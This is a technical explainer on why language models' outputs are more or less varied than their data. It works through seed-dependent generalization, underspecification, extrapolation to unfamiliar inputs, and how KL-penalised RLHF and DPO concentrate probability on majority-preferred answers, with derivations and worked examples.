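$$\left|C_k(p)-C_k(q)\right|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof compares pairs of responses drawn from the target $p$ with pairs drawn from the model $q$. Because similarity lies between 0 and 1, its average differs between the two by at most the total variation distance between the distributions over pairs, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. Two independent draws have twice the divergence of one, so $D=2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and the bound is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$.

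In the 60/40 case, the target's collision probability is 0.52. A model that gives A 80% has a collision probability of 0.68. The gap is 0.16, within the theorem's limit of 0.32. For a model that gives A 99%, the limit is above 1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The limit also grows with response length, because the divergence adds up over tokens. With an average error of 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, so the theorem is useful for a survey answer but usually not for an essay.

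The direction of the error depends on how the model is wrong. If researchers train many models on fresh samples of data, and $b$ is the difference between the average model and the target, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\sum_y\mathrm{Var}\big(q(y)\big)+\sum_y b(y)^2+2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)$$

The first two terms can only make the models more repetitive. If half the models give A 70% and half give it 50%, their average matches the target of 60%, but their mean collision probability is 0.54, above the target's 0.52. The last term can be negative, which can make the models repeat themselves too little. If every model gives A 50%, the squared bias adds 0.02 and the last term subtracts 0.04, so the collision probability falls to 0.50.

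Skobelev and colleagues first tested this on artificial languages with known probabilities. They trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes. Networks with random starting weights initially spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Their outputs were still too varied after training on the smallest datasets, but somewhat too repetitive at most larger sizes. In a second language, the networks started out favouring a small set of common tokens, and after training on 500 sequences their outputs still matched each other about four and a half times as often as the target's did. In both languages, more data brought the variety closer to the target.

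The next two experiments used human answers. The paper calls its starting models "base models", but all four were instruction-tuned assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families, so their starting values also reflect earlier post-training. On three large opinion surveys, each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with listed options. For three of the models, two answers to the same prompt matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two real respondents from the group (median over questions and groups). For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, this ratio was close to 1 from the start.

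Fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more individual survey answers brought all four models within 10% of the human level of variety on every survey. With little fine-tuning data, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to the human level on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it returned to about 1. In a typical case, every model began with at least 32% of its probability on the wrong answers, so Qwen3.5-2B started with about the right amount of variety but divided its probability among the answers in the wrong proportions. After full fine-tuning, the misplaced probability was between 6% and 11%.

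For programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of 32 programs per problem from each model with that of accepted human solutions. They used a ratio that equals 1 when a model's programs are as varied as the human ones and falls below 1 when they are more varied. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than humans did, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones, with a lowest ratio of 0.74. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards 1. Decoding settings affect these ratios, but finding models on both sides of 1 contradicts the idea that language models always lose variety.

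The fine-tuning data was much closer than web text to the many-answer case in the derivation. Many respondents answered the same survey question, and many programmers solved the same problem, so the training set contained the spread of answers.

### Web text and the answers people would give

Base models match their data best when the measure averages over a lot of ordinary text, as in the dialogue test. For a single unusual prompt, they usually give probability to several answers, but the probabilities can be far off, as they were for the mixed additions. Researchers can seldom check such a prompt against the training data, so they compare the model with an even distribution or with human volunteers. If the model differs from either, the training data might differ in the same way.

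Kang and colleagues state that a model that matches its training text also matches what people would say only if the text is representative. Frequent writers contribute more of the text than infrequent ones. Suppose 20% of adults hold some opinion, and each writes about it ten times as often as each of the other 80% writes about theirs. The 20%'s opinion then appears in $2/2.8$, or about 71%, of the texts. A perfect predictor of those texts would produce that opinion 71% of the time, although only 20% of adults would give it in a survey.

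What prompts people to write also affects the training text. Someone might eat pizza every week and never write about it, but write a whole page about trying haggis once. On a web page, a survey question may be followed by a table of results or a journalist's commentary instead of one person's reply, and a base model that continues such a page accurately will produce a table or an article. More web text would make the model better at predicting these pages, but it would not correct for who wrote them or why.

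## What training settles on when the data contain no answer

The prediction loss favours a mixture for the food prompt, but it favours no answer for the cow in the desert, because every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier with only two weights is enough to see what training does in that case. Let the feature $a$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let $b$ be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes the score

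$$f=w_a a+w_b b$$

and training reduces the squared distance between this score and its target, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Because $a$ and $b$ are equal in every training photograph, the loss is zero whenever $w_a+w_b=1$. With $w_a=1$ and $w_b=0$, the classifier uses only the animal. With $w_a=0$ and $w_b=1$, it uses only the background.

A cow in the desert has $a=1$ and $b=-1$, so its score is $w_a-w_b$. Because the two features are equal in every training example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If the starting weights are 0.4 and 0.1, the desert cow's score is 0.3 both before and after training. In a network with many layers, the features also change during training, so the score changes too, but only as a side effect of fitting the training photographs.

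*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it leaves such a choice open. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits $\beta=0.2$ with $D=10$, but also $\beta=0.6$ with $D=2$. The model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, but only about 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

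### One network and a Bayesian average

A Bayesian predictor would average over the possible rules $f$, much as the ideal text predictor averages over hidden explanations:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\sum_f p(f\mid\mathcal D)\,p(y\mid x,f),\qquad p(f\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(f)\,p(\mathcal D\mid f)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $p(f)$ is the weight of rule $f$ before training. If the animal rule and the background rule predict the training labels equally well, $p(\mathcal D\mid f)$ is the same for both, and their relative weights never change. A predictor that started with 70% on the animal rule and 30% on the background rule would assign "cow" a probability of 70% for the desert photograph, however many photographs of cows on grass it had been trained on.

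A training run produces one set of weights and therefore one function, and the loss does not push its output towards that 70%. In the regression experiments of Panwar and colleagues, transformers did average over possible functions, because the function varied from prompt to prompt in their training data and averaging lowered the loss. Uncertainty about which rule fits the training set as a whole creates no such variation within the set.

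Researchers can approximate the Bayesian average with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of many networks trained with different random seeds. The seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its examples. If 70 of 100 networks label the desert photograph "cow" with certainty and the other 30 label it "camel", the ensemble gives "cow" a probability of 70%. D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at lowering confidence on them. However, the 70% only measures how often training arrives at the animal rule, which may not be a good estimate of how likely that rule is to be right. If all 100 networks learn the background rule, the ensemble is as confident as any one of them.

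### Equal test scores, different rules

The best-known experiment used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

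They then tested the networks on sentence pairs for which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. The table gives accuracy across the 100 networks on familiar examples and on three kinds of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on those three.

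| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Subject followed by a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On familiar examples, pairs of networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, but their scores on swapped sentences show that they had learned different things from the same data. On passive sentences, nearly every network made the same mistake, labeling "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers". An ensemble of these networks would have low confidence on many of the swapped sentences but would get almost all the passive ones wrong with high confidence.

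The networks' mean score on the swapped sentences was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so most followed the shortcut on some pairs and not on others. The networks may still fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later divided the 100 networks by their scores on pairs that defeat the shortcut, and found that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

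D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the pretraining seed also matters. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the same sentence task. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores on harder tests varied much more, and networks from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. For another task, rating how similar two sentences are, they measured how closely each network's gender associations for professions followed the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to performance on the task, so doing the task well did not require a strong gender association.

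Some of the spread between seeds is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences between the fine-tuned models. Test-set noise of this size cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%.

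### Simplicity bias

The failures on passive sentences suggest that training can favour one rule in every run even when the data do not require that rule. The two-weight classifier can reproduce this preference. Suppose the background fills more of the picture than the animal, so $b$ is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The training photographs now require $w_a+2w_b=1$. If both weights start at zero, every step changes $w_b$ twice as much as $w_a$, and training ends at $w_a=0.2$ and $w_b=0.4$. The desert cow has $a=1$ and $b=-2$, so it scores $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, and the classifier labels it a camel.

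Of all the weights that fit the photographs, these have the smallest sum of squares. D'Amour and colleagues use the same property to analyze a simplified network. When several solutions fit perfectly, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. More generally, the tendency to learn whichever fitting rule is easiest for the network to represent is called simplicity bias. A random start can overcome this bias, but in this example the label changes to "cow" only if $2w_a-w_b$ is above 0.75 before training, which is unlikely when the starting weights are small. When the features were equally strong, any difference between the starting weights decided the label.

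Which rule counts as simple depends on the type of network. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier study that trained 100 networks of each of six types on data consistent with two rules. Some types learned the same rule in nearly every run, while runs of other types split between the two.

Which rule a model learns when several fit the examples also depends on the rest of the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using small language models that they trained from scratch to predict text. One task was to turn a statement into a question, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data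 fitted both rules. They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

When Qin and colleagues trained on these questions alone, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule. They then added a second task, copying statements word for word. When the copied statements had a clause between a subject and its verb, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule for questions. When the extra clauses came only at the end, the models still failed to learn it. All the models scored 100% on familiar questions.

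The copied statements contain no questions, so both rules fit the question examples as well as before. To predict a verb that follows a clause in the middle of a sentence, however, a model has to track which noun the verb belongs to, because it can't rely on the nearest noun. A model that learns this for copying can probably reuse it for questions. If so, the hierarchical rule becomes the easier one to learn when the other training examples already require this tracking.

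### Runs that never settle

Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of copied statement in five proportions and trained 50 models on each mixture, each with a different random seed. Every 2,000 steps, they tested the models on questions for which the two rules give different answers. Some runs settled, and those ended with scores of about 100% or about 0%, meaning the model applied one rule throughout. When a tenth of the copied statements had clauses only at the end, some of the settled runs followed one rule and the rest followed the other.

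Other runs never settled, and mixed data made this more common. In these runs, accuracy on the decisive questions kept rising and falling during training, although their loss and their accuracy on familiar questions were steady. The model's answers to unfamiliar questions then depend on when the developer stops training.

The variety of sentence structures in the data also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the copied statements, training was stable, but the models memorised, applying the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failing to extend it to others. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably led to the hierarchical rule. The vocabulary had only 72 words, so these thresholds won't apply to web text. Qin and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for larger models or for models that learn many tasks at once.

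### Inputs far from the data

The desert cow combines two familiar features in a new way, but other inputs have almost no familiar features. If the two-weight classifier also has a constant term $c$, so that $f=w_a a+w_b b+c$, a photograph with no animal, grass or sand scores $c$. After training on cows and camels, $c$ is 0, which is halfway between the two labels.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something similar in full-sized networks. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, the single output that a network should give if it could not see the input:

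$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{c}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(c,y_i)$$

The constant prediction that minimizes cross-entropy is the frequency of each label in the training data, and the one that minimizes squared error is the mean of the training targets. Experiments on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, compared a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs with the constant for its loss. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained another classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The more easily that classifier separated them, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool a network.

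The researchers' explanation is that training fits each layer's weights to patterns in the training data, which unfamiliar inputs match poorly. For these inputs, the numbers that each layer passes to the next shrink until the network's constant terms determine most of the output. When the researchers set these numbers to zero near the end of a trained network, the output was close to the best constant guess. They also analysed a simplified network with one constant term, which depends only on the training examples nearest to the boundary between the classes. In that network, the constant matches the best constant guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest.

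This is a kind of hedging. A network trained on ten equally common classes gives each about 10% when the input is strange enough. But these probabilities come from how common the labels are, whereas a Bayesian average would weight the possible rules by their plausibility. If 95% of the training photographs showed cows, the best constant guess for an unrecognisable picture would be a confident 95% "cow".

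The loss also determines whether the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, which is worse than the 0 for declining, so a network that falls back on these averages will decline. The networks declined more often as the images became less like those they were trained on. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined, because declining was never the right label in their training data.

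The network is therefore more likely to apply one rule with high confidence when an input, like the desert cow, has strong, familiar features that point to different answers. It is more likely to drift towards the constant when the input has few familiar features. Many real inputs lie somewhere between, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

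For a language model, the best constant guess for the next token is the overall frequency of tokens in the training text. A model that fell back on it completely would produce a jumble of common words and punctuation rather than a careful statement of uncertainty. The product-review experiment used a classifier, so it did not test this. Besides, most new prompts combine ordinary words in unusual ways. For example, a polite request for something dangerous, sent to an assistant trained only on rude ones, is more like the cow in the desert than the unrecognisable picture.

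### Repeating language-model pretraining

Pretraining is expensive, so few groups have repeated it to see what changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed in their starting weights and batches of text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent within each size, apart from two unstable runs at the largest of these sizes.

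The answers to individual questions were less consistent. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the models chose each of four options equally often, two models trained with different seeds would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Small models often don't know the right answers to these questions, so some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent guessing rather than different rules.

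Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used KL divergence to compare the full next-token distributions of models trained from different seeds. The distributions first became more alike, then less alike, and later slowly more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smallest. The models also agreed more on common tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. This fits the account so far, because the data contain more evidence about common words than about rare ones.

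The evidence is mixed for somewhat larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Prediction loss was fairly stable, but accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds had average test scores between 54.0% and 54.5%, and their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. These results do not necessarily conflict, because an average over many tests can stay level while individual abilities differ.

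Individual abilities can differ sharply between seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that models of a given size either solve reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed, with success more likely in larger models. In the Pythia runs, these abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention pattern that the task needed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, and that the starting weights and the order of the data influence which ones the model learns. To save compute, its experiments on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights replaced only the upper layer with random weights and continued training, instead of repeating full pretraining. A larger model may have room for all the competing abilities, so this source of variation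 could shrink with size, but the extra capacity does not determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the data.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that pretraining runs differ in ways the loss does not measure. Its first experiment fine-tuned models from 266 pretraining runs, each taken when it reached almost exactly the same held-out loss. The models still generalised very differently. A second experiment fine-tuned seven pretrained models 14 times each. Models from good pretraining runs always scored at least 0.31 on generalisation, while those from bad runs never scored above 0.10.

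They also combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders. Weights that had done well with their original order had no advantage, on average, with the other orders, and the same was true of orders paired with other weights. The outcome depended on the combination, so a developer could not rely on reusing starting weights that had done well once. But they ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

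### How far this carries over to large models

The clearest results, with the widest spread between runs, come from classifiers and from small language models trained on artificial grammars. A large language model trains on far more varied text, which may include an example that decides between the possible answers, as a labelled cow in the desert would for a classifier. Larger Pythia models trained with different seeds also agree more than smaller ones do, which suggests that seeds matter less at scale. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured this agreement as an average over tokens of text, and that average can be nearly perfect even if the models disagree about situations the text never covers.

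Scale did not remove the problem in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues took a large network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times. Accuracy on standard photographs averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. On photographs with altered contrast, it averaged 46.2%, and the standard deviation was about 20 times larger, at 1.9 points.

Post-training can reopen the choice between answers because it uses much less data than pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three different seeds. The models' scores on a general knowledge test varied only mildly. Some cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement like those found in people) were also consistent across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The biases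 averaged over the three seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fully fine-tuned models. The pretrained model and the instructions therefore seem to set a general tendency, while the seed affects how strongly a particular model shows it.

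## How preference training picks among answers

The prediction loss is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. After preference training, how often the model gives an answer depends on how many judges prefer it, how probable it was in the reference model and how strong the KL penalty is.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose judges compare two replies to the food prompt, A about pizza and B about sushi, and 60% of them prefer A. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response $y$ has a score $r(y)$, its reward. The probability that a judge prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

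$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $A\succ B$ means the judge prefers A to B, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring A. For a 60% chance, A's score must be higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$, and for an 80% chance, by 1.386.

The reward model learns these scores by minimising cross-entropy, so the scores preserve how divided the judges are. The language model concentrates on fewer answers later, because of how it trains on the scores.

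### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to a certain prompt, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability in the reference model. The first term is the average reward. In the second, the number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model loses for each nat of divergence from the reference model. The solution is

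$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving an identity that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also use:

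$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as matching the distribution $\pi^*$.

With two answers and a share $p$ of judges preferring A, the odds of A over B at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

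If 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the odds in favor of A are 1.5. If both answers start with equal shares, $\beta=1$ gives A a final share of 60%, matching the judges. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7, and A's final share is 98.3%.

| Judges who prefer A | Starting share of A | Final share, β = 1 | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
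| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If judges are evenly split between two answers, preference training leaves the starting shares unchanged at any value of $\beta$. Any majority shifts the shares toward the answer it prefers, and a small enough $\beta$ makes that answer nearly certain. Suppose A starts at 20% and B at 80%, and 60% of judges prefer A. At a $\beta$ of about 0.29, the judges' preference offsets A's lower starting share, and each answer ends at 50%. With a larger $\beta$, B remains more common even though most judges prefer A.

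The value of $\beta$ matters only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

### The same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation starts from the expression for the reward above. When two responses answer the same prompt, $\beta\log Z$ cancels from the difference between their rewards, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) traces the steps from there: substitute the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, then minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded judgement. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

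$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

If 60% of judges prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the model implies a 60% preference for A, so the expression in brackets must equal 0.405 for A over B. With $\beta=0.1$, the model's log odds of A over B must rise by ten times that, or 4.05. This raises the probability of A from 50% to 98.3%, as in RLHF.

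The two methods can still produce different models because they are equivalent only at an ideal optimum. If a single judge compares A and B and picks A, the recorded preference for A is 100%, and the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero. Training on other pairs may counteract this, since all pairs share the same network weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, leaves open how the method generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with training on an explicit reward.

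### Why separate rewards do not pay for variety

A judge who compares a reply about pizza with one about sushi doesn't know whether the model's last fifty replies were all about pizza. The reward model also scores each reply separately, so the average reward $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$ is a weighted average of individual scores. If pizza and sushi have the same score, always naming pizza gets the same average reward as alternating. If pizza scores slightly higher, every reply about sushi lowers the average.

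Without a KL penalty, the model that maximizes reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or to several only if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible response.

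Any reward for variety has to come from the penalty, which has two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first part favours higher entropy, and the second favours responses that were probable in the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the entropy of an even split between two answers adds only 0.069 to the objective, which a modest difference in reward can outweigh.

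In the 60/40 example with equal starting shares, if B's reward is set to 0, A's is 0.405. After the penalty, a model that copies the judges' split scores 0.241, a model that always answers A scores 0.336, and the optimum, which answers A 98.3% of the time, scores 0.338. The small amount of variety left at the optimum therefore adds only about 0.002 to the score.

Developers can still design a reward that produces a particular mixture of answers. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that this can be done by raising the reward for responses the reference model gives too rarely and lowering it for those it gives too often. Suppose the model initially gives answer A 20% of the time and the developer wants 60%, with $\beta=0.1$. The reward for A must then exceed the reward for B by 0.179, which corresponds to 54.5% of judges preferring A. Judges who do not know the model's starting probabilities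 could produce that figure only by chance.

### Majority preferences

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied this calculation to groups of people who disagree. They say $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which means training raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, the 80/20 split in the table, $\beta=0.1$ leaves the minority's answer with 0.0001% of the responses.

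They also describe a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with four options chosen by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If each option's reward is the logarithm of its share and all four start equally probable, $\beta=0.1$ gives the most popular option more than 99.99% of the probability.

Slocum and colleagues expect preference training to settle on one of two synonyms even if people have no strong preference between them. By the same arithmetic, an exact tie would leave the starting shares unchanged, but a 51 to 49 preference would give the preferred synonym a 98.2% share at $\beta=0.01$.

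In one experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO and then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often used the same doctor's name and the same relationship to the patient. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that were not words.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the lost variety. That is true only in a limited sense, since removing the penalty would make the optimum even narrower. Their more specific objection is that one number, $\beta$, controls both parts of the penalty. A developer who wants more entropy also has to tie the model more closely to the reference model. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$ and changes the optimum to

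$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of judges who prefer $y$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that starts at 20% and that 60% of judges prefer ends at 56.6%, instead of the 93.5% under the ordinary penalty.

Adding entropy improved variety with less damage than raising the temperature, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems, where a model benefits from concentrating on its most promising method. On the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%. It also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, while DPO made calibration worse than it was before preference training. The best results came from intermediate settings, which did not go as far as matching the judges' proportions.

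### Preference training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues view the same optimum more favourably, as a Bayesian posterior. In their account, the reference model is the prior, and the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is evidence about which responses are good. The posterior is $\pi^*$. They argue that maximising reward alone would collapse the model onto a few high-reward responses, and that the KL penalty prevents this by making training an update that keeps the original model's fluency and diversity.

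Both accounts use the same formula, so no calculation can decide between them. They differ on how much the evidence should count. A 60/40 preference for A multiplies its odds by 1.5 when $\beta=1$ and by 57.7 when $\beta=0.1$. Bayes' rule would give the larger figure for ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring A by 1.5 to 1. Asking more judges doesn't justify the larger figure, because the 60% already includes all their answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

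The Bayesian account fits some questions better than others. When a prompt has one correct answer and the model is unsure of it, strong evidence for that answer should move nearly all the probability to it. A preference for pizza over sushi shifts probability in the same way, even though it isn't evidence that sushi is a wrong answer to the food prompt.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty rules out mode collapse. The proof is sound, but that probability can be very small. If a response has a probability of 0.0001%, a user who asks a hundred times will almost certainly never see it.

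### Several answers with the same reward

The formula has a different consequence for tasks whose answers a program can check. If two responses both earn a reward of 1, their rewards cancel from the ratio, and

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

for any $\beta$ above zero. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and gets it wrong in the remaining 68%. If training removes nearly all the errors and reaches this optimum, the methods end at about 94% and 6%. Both are now more common, but the ratio is still 15 to 1.

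*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why training narrows a model's answers even when it works perfectly. The first is that equally rewarded answers keep the ratio of their starting probabilities. The second is that differences in reward affect probabilities exponentially. When $\beta=0.001$, a value the paper describes as common, two responses with equal starting probabilities and rewards only 0.1 apart differ in probability at the optimum by a factor of more than $10^{43}$. Replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty changes the formula, but equally rewarded answers still keep their starting ratio.

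"Designed to collapse" covers two outcomes. When answers have different rewards, training concentrates probability in a way the reference model did not. When the rewards are equal, training preserves any imbalance already in the reference model, so two answers that start equally likely would remain so.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a language model with 3 billion weights. They prompted it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They repeated the training with different penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which had the higher probability at the start.

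Their remedy gives rarer good answers a bonus that exactly cancels the difference in starting probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the method at 2% would receive a bonus of $0.1\times\log 15=0.27$ over the one at 30%. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this bonus produced the two numbers about equally often.

In a second test, which used a small chat model, open-ended prompts and a learned reward, the standard methods did less harm to variety. The number of meaningfully different kinds of answer went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and 3.88 with another, changes smaller than the measurement error. The bonus raised it to between 4.14 and 4.62. The starting model had already been through post-training, so much of the narrowing may have happened before the test.

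### Concentration during training

At the optimum, the probabilities of 1 and 2 would have kept their starting ratio, so the formula alone does not explain why the runs with those numbers ended with a single answer. The path that training takes can concentrate probability more than the optimum requires.

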